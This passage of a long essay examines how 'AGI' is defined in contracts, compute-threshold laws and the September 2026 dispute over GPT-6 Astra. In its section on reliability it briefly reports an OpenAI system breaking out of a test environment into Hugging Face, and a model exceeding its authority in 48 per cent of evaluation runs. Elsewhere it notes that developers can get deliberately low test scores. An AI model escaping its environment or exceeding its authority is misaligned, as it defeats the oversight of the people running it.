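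The panel dealt with the most obvious fault of the original clause, which let OpenAI decide for itself whether it had built AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called the old arrangement a huge conflict of interest and thought the new one was at least better structured. He also asked who was on the panel, and how its members could define something that the rest of the world could not. The announcement gave neither names nor a definition, which was a serious gap because the choice of members could decide the outcome. A panel might consist of an economist who judges by jobs, a psychologist who judges by the range of human abilities and a computer scientist who judges by speed of learning. If the economist says yes and the computer scientist says no, the psychologist decides. Even if all three are independent and honest, the result may depend on the earlier choice to appoint a psychologist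 rather than a second economist.

Committees have settled disputed terms in astronomy and medicine, but this panel's vote would have decided whether OpenAI kept paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. The Decoder had put that share at 20 per cent. On revenue of, say, 30 billion dollars a year, that is 6 billion, so each month of deliberation would have been worth 500 million dollars to Microsoft. Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so as a shareholder it would have recovered roughly 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, for a net loss of about 73 cents.

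The panel could also only verify a declaration. It might have stopped OpenAI from announcing AGI too early, but not from building AGI and keeping quiet about it, perhaps to avoid alarming customers or attracting regulators. Only Microsoft's access to the research methods had a fallback end date, 2030, which applied even if the panel never met.

### Why the companies dropped the word

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. The same day, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that nothing between the two had changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. On 27 April, the two companies replaced their agreement. Under the new one, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030,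 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, adding "as far as I can tell". Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company, and The Decoder came to the same conclusion. The announcement also does not mention access to research methods, which the October agreement had tied to the panel's verdict, so the terms of that access remain unclear.

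The clause had already lost much of its purpose. Under the October terms, AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity. But Amazon planned to invest 50 billion dollars in OpenAI, and the April agreement ended that exclusivity anyway by letting OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. After that, the clause mattered mainly for the revenue share, and a date and a maximum sum are enough to limit that.

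The companies said they wanted greater predictability, which is easy to believe. Payments that stop in 2030 or at 38 billion dollars, whichever comes first, are much simpler to value than payments that stop when an unnamed panel applies an unpublished definition. The sums had also become large. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft 10 billion dollars of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. Some of that is presumably payment for computing, which a declaration of AGI would not have stopped. When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke about AGI and GPT-6 Astra that month, the revenue share no longer depended on whether he was right.

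A disagreement like Altman and Nadella's about how near AGI is can make a contract easier to sign. If OpenAI thinks AGI is likely by 2028 and Microsoft thinks it very unlikely, both may welcome a clause that ends payments when AGI arrives, since each will believe the terms favor it. But they must also expect to agree, when the time comes, about who was right. By 2025 they did not expect to, so the clause was more likely to lead to a lawsuit than to make either company money.

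Fixed dates can go wrong too, because they stay the same whatever happens. According to The Decoder, the original clause was meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of world-changing technology. If OpenAI builds a model in 2028 that meets every definition of AGI, Microsoft will have a licence to use it for about four more years. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will ‘Exploit’ Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026) reported that Nadella told investors he intended to "fully exploit" the access he had kept. The licence is no longer exclusive, so other companies may get the technology as well. But that isn't quite the protection OpenAI had in mind in 2019, when it asked Microsoft to leave AGI to the non-profit "and the rest of humanity". The rest of humanity was not a party to the contract, and Microsoft and OpenAI could do without the word because they had only money and time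 left to divide, which they could write down directly.

### What the laws count instead

The problem is harder for legislators. They write rules for companies they have never dealt with, and they cannot renegotiate with each one when the technology changes. A company that could be fined also needs to know beforehand whether the rule covers it.

The October 2025 contract already used a measure that many legislators have chosen, the amount of computation. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to "compute thresholds" set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The companies could agree on an amount of computation even though they had left the meaning of AGI to a panel.

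Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, people usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it is trained on). A hundred thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

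The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. All three set thresholds based on training compute, and the two American laws also use a revenue threshold for their main duties.

| Law | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | Main duties above the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
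| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ operations | no test | assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than $500 million | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than $500 million | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |

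Nobody has to decide whether a model is AGI to apply any of these rules. But the European law still has to define generality. It covers "general-purpose" models, which it defines as displaying "significant generality" and performing a wide range of distinct tasks competently. That definition is vague in the same way as "highly autonomous". In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines to help developers apply it, again using a number. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model built only to transcribe speech does not count, however much compute went into it.

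The revenue test serves a different purpose, which is to limit the main duties to developers that can afford to comply. It spares a university or a small company that trains one large model, though California still gives smaller developers of such models some lighter duties. As a measure of danger, revenue has some of the faults of the 100-billion-dollar test. The computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that it would release no product before superintelligence. A developer that kept to such a plan might have no revenue, and so avoid the main duties, until it had built what the legislators were worried about. The test also takes effect late, because California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales pass 500 million dollars in March is not a large developer until the following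 January.

New York considered a third quantity, spending. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars on compute for training. This test would have covered a well-funded company with no customers. But compute tends to get cheaper, so a model that cost more than 100 million dollars to train one year could have cost less than that a few years later. After negotiations with the governor, New York adopted California's revenue test instead.

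### Certainty and accuracy

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. A regulator can check the answer from the number of chips and how long they ran, without needing a theory of intelligence. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and by then it may already be dangerous. Test results also depend on the software around the model and on how hard the testers try. A developer that wants a low score can find ways to get one, but it would struggle to hide that it had run a hundred thousand chips for a month.

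Compute is also a better proxy than profit, because it is directly connected to ability. Developers have found that larger models trained on more data generally do better, which is why they spend so much on training. But the connection is loose. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A regulator relying on compute alone would have supervised Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most of the benchmarks it used to compare them.

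A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate with time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations today could produce an equally good model with 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and an American law with a fixed threshold would no longer apply to it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more developers train above the threshold, including some whose models are unremarkable by then. The threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. It also leaves out the compute that a system uses after training. Developers found in 2024 that a model can often do much better on hard problems if it spends longer on each one, even without a comparable increase in training compute.

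The European law allows for some of these errors. Crossing 10²⁵ creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also decide that a smaller model poses systemic risk, based on factors such as its benchmark results and how many people use it, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission to look. Like Microsoft and OpenAI's arrangements, the law uses both a number and a panel, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the number removed. The Commission can also change the threshold. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

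How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, its developer has to write and publish some unnecessary documents, which may be an acceptable burden in exchange for a clear rule. If the law misses a dangerous model, the harm could be far greater, which is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the duties light. The AGI clause could not err safely on one side in this way, because a mistake in either direction would have moved billions of dollars from one company to the other. A ban on models above some level of compute would have a similar problem. A threshold that would have put DeepSeek-V3 on one side and Llama 3.1 on the other is harder to defend when the consequences are more serious.

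### Bills and orders that use the word

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that defines "artificial superintelligence" by what a system can do. Such a system could operate by itself for long periods in open-ended environments, would match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and might be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system would also count if somebody could easily modify it to have these features.

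This is a lower bar than "superintelligence" usually suggests, and roughly what Google DeepMind means by AGI. "Most", "long", "easily" and "plausibly" all have borderline cases too. These would matter less in practice because the bill does not use the definition to decide who must obey. It would require developers to put their systems through a government testing programme if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would use the definition afterwards, when assessing how likely systems are to reach superintelligence. Two officials who understood it differently might write different reports, but they would agree about which systems had to be tested.

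An outright ban on superintelligence could not put off the question so easily. To be useful, it would have to stop a developer before the machine existed, when there was nothing to compare with the definition. Officials would have to judge from the plans, and the easiest thing to measure in a plan is the compute it requires. So even if the law defined superintelligence well, officials would probably need a proxy such as compute to enforce it.

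The US government has also adopted the word, but for a different purpose. On 29 September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. The usual federal definition of AI, from a 2020 statute, is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. If Congress passed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill as written, a federal agency's spam filter would be called "Super Intelligence" even though it fell far short of "artificial superintelligence". People would have to rely on the definitions rather than the names to know what the law required.

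## GPT-6 Astra in September 2026: a dispute about facts or about a word?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, some prominent people announced that AGI had arrived, and others replied that it plainly hadn't. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer mentioned AGI, so no panel had to decide who was right. It is unclear how much of the argument was about Astra itself and how much was about the meaning of "AGI".

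### Who said what

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more cautious claim than the headlines suggested. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he told reporters that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He had been vaguer before the launch, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes a blunter remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

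Others were less cautious than that. On launch day, some journalists reported the "era" as an arrival, as Constantin (2026) did in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells OpenAI the chips for its largest computers, so he was not a neutral observer. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but the president of his company used it at the product launch.

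A claim that an era has begun is hard to refute. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, compared Brockman's claim to saying that the smartphone era began with the first smartphone, which lacked most of what phones do now. Nobody could have disproved that by testing the phone. Bauschard concluded that Astra was "proto-AGI".

The critics had different complaints. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. Ben Goertzel, who chose the term AGI for his book in the early 2000s, had been using Astra and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha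 Bach, who objects to how much text today's systems need for training, wanted a system "much more compact than us". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed as a test.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim, but an equally good reason to reject the claim that Astra isn't AGI, so her position is really that nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI.

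### What people had measured

The AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference and journal, noticed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. On 10 September it published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed, acknowledging at the start that none of them was generally accepted.

For two of the tests, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. One was Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges choosing between GPT-4.5 and a person took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so most people would expect Astra to pass. The other was the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design.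 This condition was demanding when people wrote programs line by line, but it is a strange one for neural networks, because their designers can't fully explain most of what they produce.

Other proposals on the list are harder to apply to Astra, which OpenAI supplies without a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Robot Student Test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people do for pay. The AGI Society noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence, so in September it could not be judged to have passed or failed on those.

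Many benchmark results were available, and they showed that Astra's abilities were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, it scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the harness.

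None of these figures is a percentage of human ability, though. A score of 41.4 per cent could be poor or excellent, depending on what a competent person would get with the same tools and the same time. Scores are also a poor guide to how a model ranks against others unless people compare them subject by subject. Lee did that for Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's combined index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If Astra's general level made it AGI, it would be hard to deny that Fable 5.1, two points behind, was AGI too.

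It also wasn't clear which model people were judging. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society pointed out that an ability spread over several systems is not necessarily an ability of Astra's. A claim about one model needs evidence from that model, even if the company can fairly take credit for what its models do together.

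### How long a task, and how often

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, explains how it measures the length of the tasks a model can do. METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

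By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's summary that models including Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

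If the working week is a 50 per cent horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the claim is much weaker than "does a week's work". Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of eight. METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. If that curve held at higher success rates, this model would be 90 per cent reliable on tasks of about three hours, and 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. An employer may well care about the 99 per cent horizon, but METR doesn't publish one, because it would require many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result.

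### What had changed by December

Later models improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on such tasks. METR still thought that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

Progress was slower on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a large part of what its own staff do, and had the staff mark the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that METR placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, and had placed every model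 clearly below it a year earlier. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to say how fast the models are improving.

In a similar experiment, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index.

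In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor and author Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between tests and work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, and an engineer who knows the code can do in a quarter of an hour what would take a newcomer most of a day. But a factor of 33 is a lot to explain in that way, and OpenAI reported that its models did worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

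### Banning the word

William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the opposite side. His friends argued about whether the man also goes round the squirrel. James replied that the man passes to the north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but is never behind it, because it always has its belly towards him. Once everyone agrees on that, there are no more facts to find out.

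In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers turned this kind of reply into a general test for whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the word that may be causing the trouble, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

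Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had given similar advice in *Taboo Your Words*, a 2008 essay named after a party game in which players describe a thing without saying its name. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Forbidden to say "sound", Albert talks about vibrations in the air and Barry about somebody hearing something, and both turn out to be right. Yudkowsky also forbids synonyms, which matters for AGI because people who may not say "AGI" will otherwise say "human-level" or "truly intelligent" and continue the same argument. A person can use his method when thinking alone, whereas Chalmers wants to diagnose disagreements between people and is more careful about when the diagnosis fails.

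### What remains of the argument about Astra

Part of the dispute disappears when the term "AGI" is removed. Brockman is then claiming that a machine can now operate a computer well enough to do a great deal of ordinary work, and that people will come to see this as a turning point. Walsh is claiming that the same machine fails at something an eight-year-old finds trivial. Brockman never said that Astra could do everything a child can, so each man could accept the other's claim.

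Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* is an even clearer case. The consultancy had forecast a first stage of AGI that acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", and concluded that this was coming true. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most valuable work. Someone could consistently believe that Astra met the first description and fell well short of the second. Huang wrote in his post only that AGI had arrived, without explaining what he meant by the term.

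Brockman's remark about crossing "most people's AGI threshold" is a factual claim about how people use the word "AGI", so nobody can restate it without mentioning that word. A pollster could test it by showing people what Astra does and asking whether they would call it AGI, then repeating the survey with the next model.

Other questions remain after the ban, and the most important may be whether the machine learns on the job. Brockman's interviewer, Ben Thompson, suggested that AGI might require a model that goes on learning after its makers have trained it. Existing agents mostly write notes and read them later. Brockman thought it a detail whether memory is inside the model or in a scratchpad, as long as the system can learn from you and adapt. Whether to call note-taking "learning" is a question about a word, but a firm could test how well it works by giving the same job to Astra and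 to a new graduate, then comparing their work in the first month and in the twelfth. If the graduate improved much more, notes would not be helping Astra as much as experience helps people, whatever we call them. Brockman himself said that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to show its models how the company does things, and found that many of them now made Astra perform worse. He took this as a sign that Astra generalises better, which it may well be, but it also suggests that accumulating notes is not quite the same as gaining experience.

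Reliability is also a question of fact. People can run a system to find out how often it finishes a given kind of job correctly, and whether it stays within its instructions when the job is difficult. After one of its systems broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authority. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Someone who thinks "highly autonomous" is hopelessly vague can still agree that Astra did better on that test.

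It is harder to tell whether the dispute over Goertzel's creative spark is about facts or about a word. Brockman said that the system that got into Hugging Face had done "very creative things", so the two men seem to disagree about whether OpenAI's machines are creative. If they stopped using that word as well, they might agree about everything the system did. Another of Brockman's stories somewhat supports Goertzel. Engineers with a month left before a deadline for a new chip let a model spend it finding optimisations, which they didn't read until afterwards. They then found that a number of these were already on their own list of things they would never have got round to. This is similar to Goertzel's claim that Astra does what he could do, but faster. The factual question is whether these systems can produce important ideas that experts would not have reached in any reasonable time. The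 proposed Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence that OpenAI's stronger model can, since mathematicians had tried for generations to find one.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what deserves to be called AGI. Bach and Brockman can agree that Astra read far more than any human being, and Brockman was proud that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 chips. Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need all that. Measuring Astra's electricity use again won't settle this, because he is saying what he admires in a mind. Johnson raised a similar issue when she asked why economic value should define the threshold for general intelligence, and what would become of care, responsibility and ethical judgement. People can argue for or against including these, but their arguments concern what we ought to value in a machine or in one another.

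### The people who said it had already happened

Others had made the claim before Brockman. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable but still general-purpose. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Nature*. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking. We call people intelligent even though they make mistakes and haven't mastered every subject.

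Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave the opposite answer a few months before Astra. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he was replying to people on social media rather than to the *Nature* piece, but his argument applies to both. He granted that models were superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. But he said they were worse than almost anyone at managing a project for more than a few days, navigating by sight and dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and that they couldn't beat children at *Pokémon*.

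Most of the disagreement would disappear if both sides stopped using the term "AGI". Chen and his colleagues could accept Todd's list of weaknesses without changing their conclusion, because they didn't require a machine to be good at everything. Todd could accept that the models were broad and still deny that they were AGI, because he compares them with people who are skilled at each task. He points out that we don't hire a random person to do our accounts, so beating a random person is not very interesting. That standard is sensible for somebody who wants to know when machines will replace workers, but ENIAC is the better comparison for somebody who wants to know whether a new kind of general-purpose machine exists.

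Todd's list shows why it helps to separate the facts from the verdict. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation. By September, Astra was completing nearly three-quarters of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, and OpenAI's improved software let it finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous model. That part of his list was going out of date within months, but his verdict could still hold, because any serious gap between the machine and a skilled person is enough to support it.

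Two real disagreements remain. One is about how many of the gaps could be closed by improving the harness, the software around the model. Some people told Todd that the raw intelligence was already there and needed only a better harness. He thought that some of the gaps were in the model itself, and that even if a better harness would be enough, AGI would not have arrived until someone built one. His second point is about when to call a system AGI, but engineers could test the first by freezing a model for a year, improving only the harness, and seeing which weaknesses disappear.

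The other comes from Agüera y Arcas, who told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. Without the banned term, his claim is that a machine that predicts text well enough must have learned so much about the world that people can extend it to almost any mental task. In humans, language must be largely separate from other mental abilities, because people who lose their language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division, and that they can use other programs where they are weak. If he is right, the weaknesses on lists like Todd's should disappear one after another without a fundamentally new kind of system. If some remain after years of effort, he was wrong about a matter of fact as well as any question of wording.

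When to start using the term AGI is also partly a question of fact. Todd objected that announcing AGI early is "rhetorically deflationary", because people will see that life is much as before and conclude that AGI was no great matter. He wanted to keep the word for machines that could cause explosive growth or disempower humanity. *AGI is Here* used it early in the hope of alarming people into action. Both sides want the public to take the risks seriously, but they disagree about which announcement would have that effect. They would learn more about this from an experiment with a few thousand newspaper readers than from another definition.

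### Where the test runs out

Chalmers's test assumes that people can say what they meant, but a speaker who is asked has good reason to choose the claim that is easiest to defend. If Huang had to restate his post, he could say that Astra is a remarkable product, which hardly anyone would deny. But someone who bought Nvidia shares or gave up an accounting degree after reading "AGI has arrived" had understood a much stronger claim. The two sides may then settle their dispute while the audience stays misinformed.

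A dispute about a word can still matter, as Chalmers recognises. Two lawyers may agree about everything a defendant did and intended, and still disagree about whether it was murder. Until April 2026, the AGI clause gave the term "AGI" the same sort of legal force. If OpenAI had released Astra a year earlier, its lawyers and Microsoft's might have differed only over the meaning of "AGI", but the same money would have been at stake.

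Chalmers also allows that some concepts may be too basic to explain in plainer words. Two people could then have a real disagreement that they couldn't express without the disputed word. "AGI" is unlikely to be such a word, because everyone who explains it uses other terms. "Conscious" is a better candidate, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine that is conscious or has a soul. If two of those people disagreed about whether a system was AGI, banning the term would uncover a real question about whether the system is conscious or has a soul, which no benchmark score is likely to answer.

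Breaking a big question into small ones can also hide a connection between them. Doctors who disagreed about whether two patients had the same disease could once have banned the word "disease" and agreed about every cough and fever without asking whether one germ was causing both illnesses. Similarly, people who discuss Astra's mathematics, computer use and reliability separately can still ask whether a single underlying ability explains its progress in all three, but they may not think to.

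The most common difficulty is that the sentences that replace "AGI" contain vague terms, such as "most tasks", "reliably" and "a skilled adult", and people can go on arguing about those. They can ban those terms too, but eventually somebody has to choose particular tasks and a particular group of people to compare the machine with. Walsh doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive capabilities, and he is very likely right, but he would need a list of those capabilities to show how far short it falls.

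## Scoring machines against a map of human abilities

Walsh could build on three existing proposals meant to replace argument with measurement. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a scheme for grading general AI systems, and in 2026 it added a list of the mental faculties such a system should have. In October 2025, 33 researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety turned a standard theory of human intelligence into an AGI score out of 100.

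### DeepMind's levels

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, so consciousness and resemblance to the brain are irrelevant. It should require both breadth and a standard of performance. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should count what a system could do even if nobody has put it to use, since the law may prevent a capable system from being deployed. It should use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically. Finally, it should define stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint.

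The result is a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. The examples are from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
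| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system is at a given level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at mathematics and at getting facts right, so they were Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, because a company could build an AGI and use it only as a consultant, whereas OpenAI's charter combines the two in its definition of AGI.

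The levels are a good way to reduce ambiguity. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits the Emerging level, most academic definitions fit Competent, and Morris and colleagues thought the definition in OpenAI's charter was closest to Exceptional. Two people who disagreed in 2023 about whether AGI existed could each have named the level they meant, and might have found that they agreed about what the machines could do.

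From Competent upwards, the percentiles are based on people who have the relevant skill, so a system's translations are compared with those of translators and its tax advice with that of tax advisers. Somebody who is average at their own job would rank far below the median in most other professions, so hardly anyone would count as a Competent general intelligence. The step up from Emerging, where the comparison is with unskilled people, is therefore very large. Morris and colleagues seem to break their own rule when they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert by comparing its pictures with what most people can draw, rather than with the work of illustrators.

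Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to use and how many a system must pass, because they wanted many organisations and disciplines to help build a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding to. They expected the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since people also fail at many tasks. Yet they also wrote that identifying tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. Read strictly, that would make Walsh's eight-year-old decisive, whereas a pass mark of 95 per cent would allow Astra a few childish mistakes.

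### Between narrow and general

The grid has only two columns for generality, so a program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi sits in the same column as one that plays only chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, called the scheme a valuable starting point but argued that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". Their criticism is mild, given that the grid makes generality all or nothing, and Gabriel himself works at DeepMind.

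Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a scale from G.0, for a system that can't do anything, to G.5, for one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo is at G.1 because it does one task. Waymo's driverless cars are at G.2 because they do a family of related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3 because it does several different kinds of task. A system at G.4 would handle most human cognitive domains. The gradations matter to regulators because a fault in a general system may affect hospitals, banks and schools at once, while a fault in a driverless car affects only the roads.

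The criticism applies to the grid but only partly to the text, where Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wider or narrower. Adding levels doesn't make generality easier to measure. Whether a system has mastered the majority of domains depends on whether medicine counts as one domain or forty. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also both at G.3, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much more capable and could operate a computer.

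### Ten faculties and no total

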